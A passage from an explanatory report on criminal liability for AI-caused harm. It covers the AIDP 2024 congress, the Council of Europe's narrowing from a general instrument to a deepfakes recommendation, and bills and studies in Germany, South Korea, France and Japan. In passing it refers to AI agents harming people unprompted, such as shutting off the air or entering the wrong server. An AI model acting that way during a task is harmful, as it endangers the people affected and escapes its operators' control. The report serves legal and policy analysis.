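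At the plant, this kind of exemption would matter most to the developer's company in France, which a court could otherwise convict because its tests included too few night shifts. The exemption would protect the company if it had run every test set out in official guidelines. It would not protect a manager who received the report about the storeroom and did nothing. Nor would it protect the safety manager, since no sensible guideline would let one person approve 300 such requests in a shift.

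### From a general instrument to deepfakes

Scholars and governments have also tried to develop common rules. The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP, from its French name) devoted its 2024 congress in Paris to AI and criminal justice. According to the AIDP programme, participants heard the results of four colloquia. The colloquium on criminal liability, with Picotti as general rapporteur, asked whether AI would lead to a crisis or a rebirth of the traditional categories of criminal law. The colloquium on international law, held in Opatija, Croatia, adopted resolutions calling for human supervision of autonomous weapons, according to the University of Wrocław's *Section IV*. Such resolutions can influence legislators but do not bind them.

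The governments of the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, asked the European Committee on Crime Problems to draft a legal instrument on criminal liability and AI by the end of 2025. Such an instrument can extend beyond Europe. Japan, for example, has joined the Council's Convention on Cybercrime.

In a 2024 paper meant as a starting point, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez separated deliberate misuse of AI from harm that happens while people use it in good faith. For deliberate misuse, they thought existing offences might often be enough, with new provisions for problems such as deepfakes and software built for hacking. For harm from good-faith use, they asked countries to consider either a common threshold for criminal negligence or a narrow exemption, but left open the option of no special legislation.

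In July 2025 the committee's working group sent governments a questionnaire. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026), which records the committee's June 2026 meeting, the group discussed the results on 18 December 2025 and concluded that the subject was too broad for a general instrument. Governments were most concerned about deepfakes, so the group decided to work only on those. In February 2026 a majority chose a non-binding recommendation over a treaty.

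*Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), written that month, still begins with the original task of drafting an instrument on criminal liability. In May the group agreed to extend the draft from sexually explicit images to intimate ones, and revised the draft's provisions on sentencing and possession. It planned to examine the next version section by section in October, before the committee's meeting of 24 to 26 November. *89th CDPC Plenary Meeting* (Wahl, 2026) also describes the project as a draft recommendation on deepfakes.

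The choice is understandable because a person who makes a sexual deepfake usually does so on purpose and has an identifiable victim, so countries can agree fairly easily that this should be a crime. They would find it much harder to agree on negligence, because a common rule would have to reconcile the French distinction between direct and indirect harm, the German rules on attribution, and the rules of many other countries. But the recommendation does not address harm that no human intended, which was the most difficult part of the original task.

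The subject seems unlikely to return soon. At the end of the June meeting, the Council of Europe's director general for human rights and the rule of law encouraged members to think about priorities for 2028 and 2029. The examples in the record include corruption, cryptocurrencies and fireworks, but not liability for AI. They also include road safety and an old convention on traffic offences, which might give governments a chance to discuss automated vehicles.

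### Bills and studies in the four countries

National legislators have also focused on people who deliberately misuse AI. Tech Policy Press' *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Germany's justice ministry consulted the public in spring 2026 on a bill against digital offences such as cyberstalking, harassment and deepfakes. In 2024, South Korea made possessing or watching sexual deepfakes a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Neither reform addresses harm that an agent causes by itself, such as by shutting off the air or entering the wrong server.

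The German bill to raise corporate fines could matter more for unintended harm, although it does not mention AI agents. The French government has told the Council of Europe that it plans no special rules on negligence and AI for now.

Japan has studied the problem most directly, but mainly for automated vehicles. In May 2024 a working group of its Digital Agency recommended clearer safety standards and independent investigations of accidents. An independent investigator could find out why a vehicle failed without deciding whom to punish. This would address part of Inatani's concern without a settlement, provided that engineers' statements to the investigator could not be used in a criminal trial. The same arrangement could work for other AI agents, and legislators would not first have to agree on a new offence.
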